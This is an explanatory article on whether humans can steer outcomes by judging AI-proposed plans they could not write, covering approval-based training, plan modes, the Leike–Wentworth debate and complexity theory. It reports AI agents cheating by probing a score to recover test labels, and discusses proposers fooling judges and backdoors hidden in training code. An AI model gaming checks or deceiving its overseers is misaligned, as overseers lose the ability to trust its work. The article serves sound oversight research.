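# Generation-verification gap when humans pick among AI-proposed plans

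## People who choose and AI systems that propose

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which producing a good answer is harder than recognising one. Sudoku has a wide gap because a puzzle can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. In AI safety, the gap matters when a person states a goal, an AI system proposes one or more plans for reaching it, and the person accepts, rejects, edits or chooses among them. People or other AI systems then carry out the plan. The hope is that the person can direct the outcome even though she could not have written the plans, because judging a plan is easier than making one.

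Suppose a hospital manager wants to shorten waits in the emergency department. She knows the building, the staff and the budget, but she has no training in operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as queues and rotas. An AI system sends her five plans. The first sets up a fast track for minor injuries. The second moves some of the doctors' hours from morning to evening. The third puts a senior doctor at the front desk to order tests while patients are still queueing. The fourth sends inpatients home before ten in the morning, assuming that emergency patients mostly wait for beds upstairs. The fifth leaves everyone's job unchanged but uses software to recompute the order in which doctors see patients every fifteen minutes, based on a forecast of arrivals. The AI system predicts the biggest improvement from this queue-rule plan, which is also the one she would never have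 thought of and the one she understands least.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, and it may branch depending on what happens. The *proposer* writes the plans, and the *judge* accepts, rejects or picks among them. The *menu* is the set of plans in front of the judge. *Generation* means producing a plan. *Evaluation* means judging how good a plan is, on its own or compared with another. *Verification* is a stricter kind of evaluation, in which the judge establishes that a plan meets a stated condition. The manager verifies that the fast track costs less than her budget allows, but she only evaluates it when she decides that she prefers it to the evening shifts.

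The judge's *unaided planning ability* is the quality of the plan she would have written alone. *Steering* means changing the result by her choices, as opposed to receiving whatever the proposer would have delivered anyway. Getting a better result than she could have planned alone does not require steering. Suppose all five plans beat anything the manager could devise, and she always takes the one at the top of the list. Waiting times fall further than they would have under her own plan, but her choices have not changed the result. If she instead rejects the early-discharge plan because she will not send frail people home before their relatives can collect them, she has steered, even if the plan she ends up with shortens waits no more than her own would have.

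### Why choosing might beat writing

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue long-range aims nobody gave them. An obvious precaution is to have humans make the long-range plans and give AI workers only short tasks. Developers can encourage this by rewarding a system only for near-term results, which researchers call myopic training. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning. According to the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the user must then work out which early steps deserve credit for later success, and this limits the agent's ingenuity and performance. If the hospital manager has to write the long-range plan herself, the system can improve the department only about as well as she can plan, no matter how many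 AI workers it has.

Letting her approve plans instead of writing them looks like a way out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, teaches an agent to maximise the reward for its next action plus all the rewards it can expect afterwards. Their method drops the expected later rewards and puts a human-style forecast in their place. The agent maximises

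r(immediate) + r(approval),

where the approval term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent trained this way can still act with the distant future in view, but it has no incentive to learn foresight that makes no sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents will not learn a strategy that people cannot understand, whether it is harmful or excellent. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have given it a low score.

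Approval also has a limit, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*. If an agent acts only in ways its overseer rates highly, the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano then asked why the overseer would use such an agent instead of doing the job himself. Some of his answers are about labour, since one overseer can cover many agents. Others are about better judgement. The agent acts on a prediction of how the overseer would rate an action after long thought, so the imagined overseer can spend far more time on each decision than a real one could, examine it in much finer detail, and use powerful computers and many assistants. An earlier agent can also advise the overseer of a later one.

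If "the overseer's ability" in that minimum means the ability to plan, approval gains the manager little beyond saved effort. If it means the ability to *rate* plans, the best plan she could get might be much better than any she could write. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of a user who could teach an agent to do a backflip without being able to do one. This is evidence that people can rate some things better than they can do them, but a backflip is over in a second and everything that matters about it is visible, while the early-discharge plan would play out over months, across several departments.

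Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for building on this arrangement in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). In his model, people supply goals as prompts, several generative models return diverse plans, critics help with selection, and separate task-bound agents carry out the chosen plan in increments while monitors watch. He argues for this model over the picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals and does not disclose its plans. Rejecting a plan is routine, because generative models produce many outputs and users discard most of them. The plans must also be readable descriptions, since other components act on them, and Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

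Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this with the way institutions already run large projects. Planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, and operational units do bounded jobs. Spacecraft reach the Moon this way, although no single person understands everything. Drexler expects the pattern to scale to superintelligent capability in every role, but he leaves the choosing to humans, with AI advisers that point out problems and clarify trade-offs. The proposal therefore depends on those humans being good enough at choosing. The Moon comparison supports that assumption less than it seems to, because the decision-makers in a space programme choose among plans from people roughly as capable as themselves.

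### Plan modes

The most common form of this arrangement today is probably the *plan mode* of a coding agent, an AI system that reads and changes software on a programmer's behalf. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for its agent Claude Code, lists the user's options once the plan is ready. She can approve it and let the agent run, approve it but review each edit, tell the agent what to change and keep it planning, or rewrite the plan herself in a text editor. Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes a similar sequence that starts with clarifying questions, and recommends it for complex features with several valid approaches. If the finished software is wrong, Cursor advises users to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is often faster than fixing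 the work through follow-up requests. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the company's agent can also enter the mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous.

In Claude Code, the first approval option normally switches the session to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's individual actions in place of the user. This is close to the division of labour described above, in which the person judges the plan and machines do and check the short tasks.

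Even so, plan modes are an easy version of the problem. The user normally gets one plan at a time rather than several to choose from. She is usually a programmer who could have written a plan herself, and she can run the result and often undo it. The hospital manager has none of these advantages. Even among programmers, plan review was often shallow, according to interviews with ten practitioners in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026).

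### Four jobs for a judge

People say "checking the plan" for at least four different jobs, and a judge who is good at one may be hopeless at another.

The easiest kind of check is whether a plan meets a stated condition, such as staying under budget or keeping every nurse within the legal limit on hours. Often a machine can do this. The planning tool that Felder and colleagues built prompts the agent to attach criteria to each phase of its plan and to sort them. Some criteria come with a command to run and the result to expect. The rest, such as whether a screen layout looks right, go to a human because no reliable automatic test exists. The manager cannot so easily delegate thinking of the conditions, and a plan can satisfy every condition she wrote down and still be bad.

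A person can compare two plans without estimating the effect of either. The manager may feel sure that the fast track is better than the evening shifts with no idea how many minutes either would save. She may even rank them correctly when both would make things worse than they are now.

Scoring a single plan tells her whether to go ahead at all. She needs to estimate how far waits would fall, or at least judge whether the plan beats doing nothing. A user in plan mode faces the same task when there is only one plan to accept or reject. Accurate scores would also settle every comparison between plans, but she could not derive the scores from comparisons alone. A score is a forecast, and confirming it can take a long time. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take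 years to verify.

The manager can also look for flaws in a plan. For example, she reads that inpatients will leave before ten, and remembers that the hospital pharmacy, which hands them their medicines, opens at ten. She can spot this because she knows her own building, without any operations research. A flaw like this can be a reason to reject or repair the plan. She learns a lot from finding one real flaw but little from an hour of searching that finds none, especially with the queue-rule plan, where she would not know where to look.

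Some evidence from language models suggests that the form of the judgement matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer each mathematics question 128 times and then judge their own answers in several ways. One method had the model label an answer correct or incorrect, another had it reason in writing and give a score, and a third ran a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. For some medium-sized models, selecting answers by label produced no improvement, but selecting them by written reasoning and a score did. The methods also differed significantly in which answers they rated as good. The labelling method allowed no written reasoning, so part of the contrast may come from longer reasoning rather than from the change from labelling to scoring.

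### Two meanings of the gap

Song and colleagues were studying self-improvement, in which a model learns from those of its own answers that it judges to be good. This is the usual setting for the phrase "generation-verification gap" in machine learning, where it mostly compares one model's answers with the same model's checks. Their definition, for a generator f and a verifier g, is

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f),

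where J is average quality on the task. The gap is what the checking adds. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar test: the gap is positive when picking from several answers gives higher accuracy than a single answer does.

Researchers define the gap differently. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of questions for which at least one of the model's answers is right, minus the share for which the selection method picks a right one. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, for example, a single answer might be right for 60 questions on average, while 90 questions get at least one right answer and the selection method picks a right answer for 80. The gap is then about 20 points by the definition in *Mind the Gap* and 10 by Saad-Falcon and colleagues' definition. With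 a perfect verifier, the first figure would rise to 30 and the second would fall to zero. A report that the gap has closed can therefore mean either that verification improved or that it stopped helping, depending on the definition.

The term "generation-verification gap" also covers different kinds of task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual gaps (recognising a name versus recalling it), computational gaps (checking a solution versus finding it) and aesthetic gaps (seeing that a page of Shakespeare is brilliant versus writing it). A hospital plan involves all three to some degree.

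The manager's situation calls for a different comparison, between a human judge and a stronger AI proposer that do not share the same knowledge. The manager can also make mistakes when checking. For this reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical treatment of people questioning a model's answers, separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. A costing template that leaves out pension contributions is a faulty check even if the manager fills it in correctly, whereas typing the wrong salary into a good template is an error in carrying out the check.

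Results about models that grade themselves do not transfer directly to a manager choosing among an AI's plans. The closest evidence in *Mind the Gap* comes from trials that used different models as generator and verifier. The gain from checking grew with the verifier's capability and shrank as the generator became more capable. If people behave like models in this respect, a manager facing a far stronger proposer would gain the least from checking. But the trials measure that gain against the generator's own average, so a small gain would mean that her choices added little. It would not mean that her patients waited longer than they would have under a plan of her own.

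The human case thus has two baselines. The question is whether a judge who accepts, rejects, edits and picks among plans she could not have written can get better results than she would have by planning unaided and, because of her choices, better results than the proposer would have delivered without her.

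## The claim that evaluating is easier than generating

Much current AI practice assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Developers reward models for answers that pass a check, or have a model write many answers and keep the best. Both methods are worthwhile only if judging takes little effort and is fairly reliable, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as their working premise. The usual argument for the assumption, given for example in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), is that a writer has to search a vast space of possible answers, while an evaluator only has to examine one. That paper adds that when no exact check exists, choosing by judgement raises the expected quality of the result but cannot guarantee a correct one.

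The best-known argument for extending this to human judges comes from Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which he published while working on alignment at OpenAI. He wanted to build an AI system that does alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and have human researchers evaluate its output. This speeds up research only if evaluating the work takes much less effort than doing it. Leike thought it does, because he found evaluation easier than generation almost everywhere he looked.

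### Leike's five kinds of evidence

The argument for this claim begins with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. If they are right, many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find.

Leike next turned to games, arguing that any sport worth watching has to be easy to follow and hard to play well. Most of a football crowd can read the scoreboard, and viewers of the strategy game StarCraft can tell who is ahead from each player's units and economy. He conceded that judging a chess position well can be difficult. Judging a plan differs from watching a game because it requires predicting whether the plan will work, while spectators mostly judge how a game is going.

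Buyers of consumer products such as smartphones are closer to the hospital manager's position, because they could not build the product themselves. They can still compare phones, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Leike also gave nutritional supplements as an example of a product that buyers cannot evaluate themselves. Supplements often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their sellers claim, and finding out takes laboratory equipment that buyers do not have.

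Leike's argument about jobs was economic. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If the assessments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped assessment would do better than those that paid for it. This shows at most that the assessments are worth their modest cost, and Leike did not claim that they give companies a perfect signal.

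For academic research, he estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least a few months of full-time work, or over 1,000 hours, while four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours. Yet when the conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of the time, and 94% of the time for the highest-rated papers, those chosen for talks or "spotlights".

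Chance alone could produce much of this agreement. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's real acceptance rate, they would both accept one paper in sixteen and both reject nine in sixteen, agreeing 62.5% of the time. If the 94% counts decisions on all papers, two committees that each picked 3% of them at random for special honours would match it. The reviews contain some signal, which is all that Leike needed, but two committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike acknowledged this when he limited his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, whether or not the paper adds to human knowledge.

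Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, though anyone can encrypt one. Another important caveat, he wrote, is adversarial inputs, meaning work built to fool the evaluator. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who has never heard of this trick will miss it when reading the training code. He also left open whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write when running it is too dangerous because it might break out of its test environment. In that case, he thought, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

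### Four premises

"Evaluation is easier than generation" sounds like a single claim. To support the hospital manager, it has to contain at least four:

1. Evaluation costs less than generation for people of equal skill.
2. The saving is large enough that a judge much weaker than the proposer can still evaluate the work.
3. This holds for plans, as well as for phones, proofs and conference papers.
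4. It still holds when the proposer is trying to fool the judge.

The first premise does not entail the second. Suppose plans come in grades from 1 to 100, writing a plan of grade *q* takes skill *q*, and judging it takes skill 0.8*q*. Evaluation is then easier than generation at every grade. A judge with skill 50 can write plans up to grade 50 and judge plans up to about grade 62. If a proposer with skill 100 hands her its best plan, she would need skill 80 to judge it. With skill 50, she could judge it only if judging took at most half the skill of writing. She still benefits from evaluation being easier, because she could ask for simpler plans and get one of grade 62, which is better than any she could write. But she could not judge the proposer's plans above that grade.

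Leike's NeurIPS figures are about the first premise. Reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves, so the figures compare the hours that writing and reviewing take people of roughly equal skill. An operations researcher might check the queue-rule plan in an afternoon after a colleague took a week to write it. The hospital manager could not check it even in a month without learning operations research in that time. Leike's own statement of the principle is also limited to similar ability, since he wrote that people with AI assistance would have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators".

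Phones and football are better evidence for the second premise, because buyers and spectators are less skilled than the people whose work they judge. But the phone already exists, the buyer can hold it and return it, and thousands of other people have reviewed it. None of this is possible with a plan until someone carries it out. The manager's position is closer to that of Leike's reviewer who may not run the code.

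On the fourth premise, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a good verifier's approvals should track the truth, that it should take few resources to use, and that a generator trained against it should not be able to win approval for false claims. The paper argues that everything people use outside formal domains such as proofs and games, including human raters, fails the last requirement under enough pressure. However, the experiment it cites used a learned reward model, a program that imitates human ratings. We would need evidence about human raters themselves to know whether they fail in the same way, and how soon.

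### Leike since 2022

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described the judge's task in almost the same terms as the manager's problem. He said human raters could ask whether a proposed research direction seems better than any they could have thought of. That requires people to recognise work above their own level. He also said that training on human feedback alone would not scale, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

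By January 2026 he was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than ever, but his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is cautious about evaluation. He wrote that alignment researchers are working "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, improving them would feel like chasing a higher score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear measure of success, and had made little progress. They did not really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so their methods had little to add.

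Leike is optimistic partly because his goal is smaller. He wants an AI researcher about as good as the human ones, and he expects human experts to be able to read its work because it is in their own field. The judges and the proposer would then have similar skill, so his argument avoids the second premise instead of defending it. The argument is less useful to someone like the manager, who is choosing among plans from a field she never studied.

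In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying AI agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. Nine agents worked on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Each method's score, from 0 to 1, measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model it closed. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning known methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

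That is a direct report of the saving Leike predicted, although the authors do not say how many hours they spent, and they had an automatic score for identifying ideas worth reading. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the authors had foreseen. Some worked out the correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The authors expect that if developers reward only results, agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that evaluation, in the sense of setting up experiments whose results people can trust, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. In 2022, Leike had treated evaluation as the easy part, which he wanted to leave to people. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that AI agents' methods for reducing failures such as deception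 did better than experienced researchers' ideas, again on tasks where benchmarks could measure success.

### Wentworth's halting program

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the general claim in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that people who think checking is easier have often learned this from problems in NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their experience therefore supports the claim only for problems where checking is easy. Leike's remark about sports worth watching is open to the same objection, because sports that draw large crowds tend to be ones that spectators can follow.

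Wentworth then gave a problem where generating is easier than evaluating. Some computer programs eventually stop, or *halt*, and others run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agents depend on the overseer's ability to rate actions, replied in the comments. He thought most people get the intuition from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and he can tell that a piece of software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. He said the halting example shows only that borderline cases can be hard to judge. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better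 ruler. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, stopping if it finds one, can ask for a different program.

Wentworth answered that the difficulty lies in having to cover every possible input, rather than in borderline cases. Checking is especially hard when an adversary is looking for the one input that will fool the checker, and asking for another attempt helps little if that attempt is also designed to fool her. Reviewing papers seems easy, he argued, only because reviewers do not have to catch every error, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

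Christiano pointed out that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. He said that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to check everywhere an attacker could hide a single flaw. But he then applied the original idea again, arguing that finding a security flaw is very hard but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, and that people could get such reports from other AI systems. So he asked for a different counterexample, a flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after it was pointed out.

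Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence, since they have a reputation for unreliability even though each side's lawyer points out the holes in the other's case. He also suggested looking at a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs. Christiano answered that people can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software an attack can settle the argument. He had looked at results from the underhanded C competition, in which entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone explained them. He said he was interested in harder cases and offered Wentworth the last word.

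One reader was still unsatisfied. If people fix each problem an AI system points out until it points out no more, the reader asked, why should anyone believe that no problems remain? Christiano had left the discussion by then. Another reader suggested that the two men were defending different claims that could both be true: doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy.

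That seems right for the halting example, but Christiano's two remedies may do less for a manager. Sending unclear work back loses nothing if there is an equally good plan that she can follow, and a clearer version of the early-discharge plan may well exist. But the queue-rule plan may be the best of the five because it uses patterns in arrivals that she cannot follow, and in that case each request for something simpler gives up some of the benefit. The other remedy requires someone to find the flaw first, which can take years even when the flaw is easy to confirm. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood pointed out the error. Confirming it was then easy, as Christiano would expect, and Kempe himself conceded it.

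### Flaws that buyers never notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth turned from theorems to household products. He guessed that if he researched his keyboard, chair, water bottle or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed, that made his life worse and that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers do not know what to look for, so the flaw does not affect what they buy and the manufacturer has no reason to remove it. He expects that when people delegate alignment research to AI, the results will likewise have important flaws that nobody notices.

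His examples in the comments are about evaluators who lack something other than computing power. He could not write a test for whether a refrigerator best serves his long-term values, because he does not understand those values well enough. If a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product and it fails at launch, the worker who made one connector may never learn whether he did his job properly. A contractor's code can in principle be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet a specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code.

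AI judges have a version of this last problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* distinguishes applying a set of criteria from writing one, which it treats as generation from scratch. It cites earlier work in which model-written marking schemes were much worse than human-written ones because the models were bad at choosing criteria, not at applying them. If the same holds for people judging plans, the manager may be able to answer every question on a checklist but fail to include one about when the pharmacy opens.

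Readers of the 2024 post reasonably objected that any product looks flawed to someone who studies it long enough, and that a buyer has only a little time to study it. One said that researching popular products mostly taught him about clever features he had missed. People also benefit enormously from relying on goods they could not make.

Both sides can be right because they use different baselines. Wentworth compares his refrigerator with the one he would have bought if he had understood refrigerators, while his critics compare it with the one he could have built. The critics' comparison suggests that the manager may well do better by picking a plan than by writing one. Wentworth's suggests that her picking will not influence any feature she fails to notice, so on those features she gets whatever the proposer supplies. He thinks his view is testable, but that testing it would take a lot of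 work because someone would have to research many products in depth.

### The air conditioner test

Wentworth had already tried this with one product, the portable air conditioner. Many cheap models have a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window, and warm air leaks into the room to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outside air to carry the heat away. Wentworth claimed that single-hose units are so inefficient that buyers would not choose them if they understood the problem, and that markets had failed to fix it because buyers do not notice it.

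Christiano thought the loss was smaller and partly visible to buyers. In *Preregistration* (2022), the thread where Wentworth announced the test beforehand, Christiano estimated the share of cooling that a single-hose unit loses as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

The numerator reflects the heat that each unit of leaking air brings in, and the denominator reflects the heat that each unit of exhaust carries out. With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 120°F, the loss is 10/40, or 25%. He expected a loss of 25 to 30%, which meant two hoses would keep the room 33 to 43% further below the outdoor temperature than one. Wentworth predicted that the room would be at least 50% further below, with a median guess of about 100%. Others in the thread worried that his home-made cardboard hose would leak or fail, and one doubted that the room's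 final temperature was the right thing to measure.

Both predictions failed. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), the second hose increased the temperature difference by 10% with the fan on low, from 20.6°F to 22.7°F, and by 19% with the fan on high, from 18.7°F to 22.2°F. This was apparently because the room was 13.1°F cooler than the air outside even with the air conditioner off. Cooler neighbouring rooms were probably keeping its temperature down, or it was warming up very slowly. Either way, the air conditioner did not cause most of the difference Wentworth measured.

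He therefore compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. By this measure, one hose on high fan cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, roughly the doubling he had predicted. Christiano's formula also gave 75 to 180% once Wentworth put in the real temperatures, mainly because the exhaust was much cooler than Christiano had assumed. But Wentworth chose this analysis after seeing the data, and he warned readers to be suspicious of it. The result also depends on the correction used, because outdoor temperatures had dropped by the time he ran the test with the machine off. Subtracting the 13.1°F gap from the other gaps instead makes two hoses about 1.6 times as effective as one on high fan and 1.3 times as effective on low.

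Even a clean result would have settled only the physics, while the dispute was about what buyers notice, which nobody measured. Christiano had pointed out that the official US rating already marks single-hose units down by about 15%, so he thought the part of the loss hidden from buyers might be nearer 10%. Wentworth answered that a second hose costs about $20 on a machine that sells for $300 to $500, and that buyers would surely pay for it if they knew about the loss. An engineer objected in the comments that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is what people buy it for, and that anyone who wants a two-hose machine can buy one.

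In this episode, two capable people with a formula, a set of thermometers and public criticism of the design in advance could not easily establish how good an air conditioner was. Wentworth's main lesson was that a chosen measure will fail to capture what it was meant to, especially on the first try. Still, testing the machine took far less work than designing and building one would have, so the first premise holds. The difficulty was knowing what to measure, and the manager would face the same difficulty with five plans, which, unlike an air conditioner, she cannot test at home.

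### Yudkowsky's argument that powerful plans are uncheckable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more radical point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that someone in the thirteenth century who saw the full design of an air conditioner would still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

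Yudkowsky's argument concerns "pivotal acts", actions large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. If people could already carry out such an act, they would not need a powerful AI system to plan it. So the plan has to use something about the world that the system knows and people do not, which means people cannot work out the plan's consequences from their own knowledge. If they can understand all the effects of a system's plan in advance, he argues, the system is much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that human checking cannot make a plan safe to use if the plan is powerful enough to save the world.

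If this is right, the second premise is false for the plans that matter most, even if the proposer is honest. Yudkowsky adds that a system which understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive the people inspecting them.

People can sometimes check a plan they could not have made, so the argument is incomplete. A mathematician can follow a proof that uses an idea she would never have had, because she learns the idea as she reads. The medieval observer could also learn some physics, or ask someone to build a small air conditioner and put a hand in front of it. Yudkowsky can rule out such checks only with his other point, that a plan works through a large and poorly understood world. How far he is right seems to depend on whether people can test the unfamiliar parts of a plan separately and on a small scale before they commit to anything they cannot undo. They can probably do this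 for the queue-rule plan by running it on one quiet ward for a week, but a plan to save the world may not allow a trial.

"All the effects" is also a demanding standard. The manager does not know all the effects of her own evening-shift plan, and she would still be right to adopt it if it looked good on balance. But Yudkowsky has in mind a situation where one hidden flaw could kill everyone, and there a plan that looks good on balance is not good enough. The argument applies less to Leike's proposal, because he asks people to check research from a system near their own level instead of a plan for saving the world.

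People might also accept a plan without checking it because they trust the process that produced it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process behind it. He treats much of the alignment problem as a question of what to do when people can rely less on checking outputs. Yudkowsky's argument about plans does not rule out relying on the process, although elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* he says that nobody knows how to verify that a trained system has the inner properties its developers want. A manager who accepts the queue-rule plan because they trust the process is not steering the outcome by evaluating the plan.

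## What complexity theory says about finding and checking

Leike and Wentworth borrowed from computational complexity theory, the field that studies how much time, memory or randomness a computer needs to solve a problem. The field has exact definitions of "easy to find" and "easy to check", and the hospital manager can use its results only where her problem fits those definitions.

### Quick checks and certificates

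An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. Computer scientists roughly define "fast" as polynomial time, because fixed powers of n grow far more slowly than exponentials such as 2^n. When n goes from 10 to 100, n² goes from 100 to 10,000, while 2^n goes from about a thousand to about 10^30.

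P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm, the checker, can confirm every "yes" when given the question and a *certificate*, which is extra information whose length is at most a fixed power of the question's length. The checker accepts at least one certificate if the right answer is yes and none if it is no. For Sudoku, the question is whether a puzzle has a solution, and the certificate is a filled-in grid. The definition does not specify who finds the certificate or how long that takes, and it does not require a quick check for a "no".

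Suppose the manager has to decide which of four doctors, Ahmed, Brown, Costa and Dunn, work on Saturday night. She has five rules, and a rota satisfies a rule if at least one of its three parts is true:

1. Ahmed works, or Brown works, or Costa works.
2. Ahmed is off, or Brown is off, or Dunn works.
3. Ahmed is off, or Brown works, or Costa is off.
4. Ahmed works, or Costa is off, or Dunn is off.
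5. Brown is off, or Costa works, or Dunn is off.

Rule 2, for example, is a way of saying that Ahmed and Brown may not work together without Dunn.

Someone proposes Brown and Costa for the rota. Rule 1 is satisfied because Brown works, rules 2 and 3 because Ahmed is off, rule 4 because Dunn is off, and rule 5 because Costa works. The manager has verified the rota in five steps. A proposal of Brown and Dunn would have failed at rule 5, because they would both be working without Costa.

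To find a rota without help, she could try every combination. Each doctor either works or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Six satisfy all five rules, so she might try ten that fail before finding one that works. If no rota worked, she would have to try all 16 to be sure. With 30 doctors there are more than a billion combinations. With 100 there are about 10^30, and a computer would need about 40 trillion years to test them all at a billion a second. Checking one proposed rota for those 100 doctors against 400 rules would take only 400 steps.

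Computer scientists call this problem *3-SAT*, for satisfiability with three parts to a rule. The doctors are the variables and the rules are the clauses. With n variables, a naive search may have to try all 2^n yes-or-no assignments.

A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also let us find a solution, even though 3-SAT is only the problem of deciding whether one exists. The manager would first ask whether any valid rota exists, and then whether one exists in which Ahmed works. If so, she would put Ahmed on the rota, and if not, she would leave him off. She would then do the same for Brown and each remaining person, and would have a complete rota after five questions. 3-SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means that an algorithm can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

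### What P ≠ NP would and would not mean

P ≠ NP means that at least one problem in NP is not in P. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, this is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves every instance of 3-SAT in polynomial time. Nobody has proved or disproved P ≠ NP, but most computer scientists believe it, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

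The claim that P differs from NP is about the worst case. It would be true even if every algorithm were slow only on rare, contrived lists of rules. Programs called SAT solvers already handle many large practical instances quickly, and a real hospital's rota may well be among them. In the cases people care about, a machine might find solutions almost as easily as it checks them, whether or not P equals NP.

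It also describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and sets no limit at any particular size. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but useless in practice, since it needs 10^100 steps for an input of ten symbols. One that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential but needs only about a million steps for 20,000 variables. Basu and Sabin similarly note that a proof of the opposite result, that P equals NP, might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

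By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. This is a more serious limit for the argument about plans, and it is the basis of Wentworth's objection to Leike. P ≠ NP means that finding a solution is sometimes hard, but it is no evidence that any new kind of problem, such as judging a plan for an emergency department, has a quick check.

Finally, the checker in the definition is a machine that makes no mistakes. A person who misreads one rule in a hundred has less than a 2% chance of applying 400 rules correctly. Certificates can also be far too long or obscure for people to follow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, some with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost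 none of these proofs, although a computer had already verified the ones in Lean.

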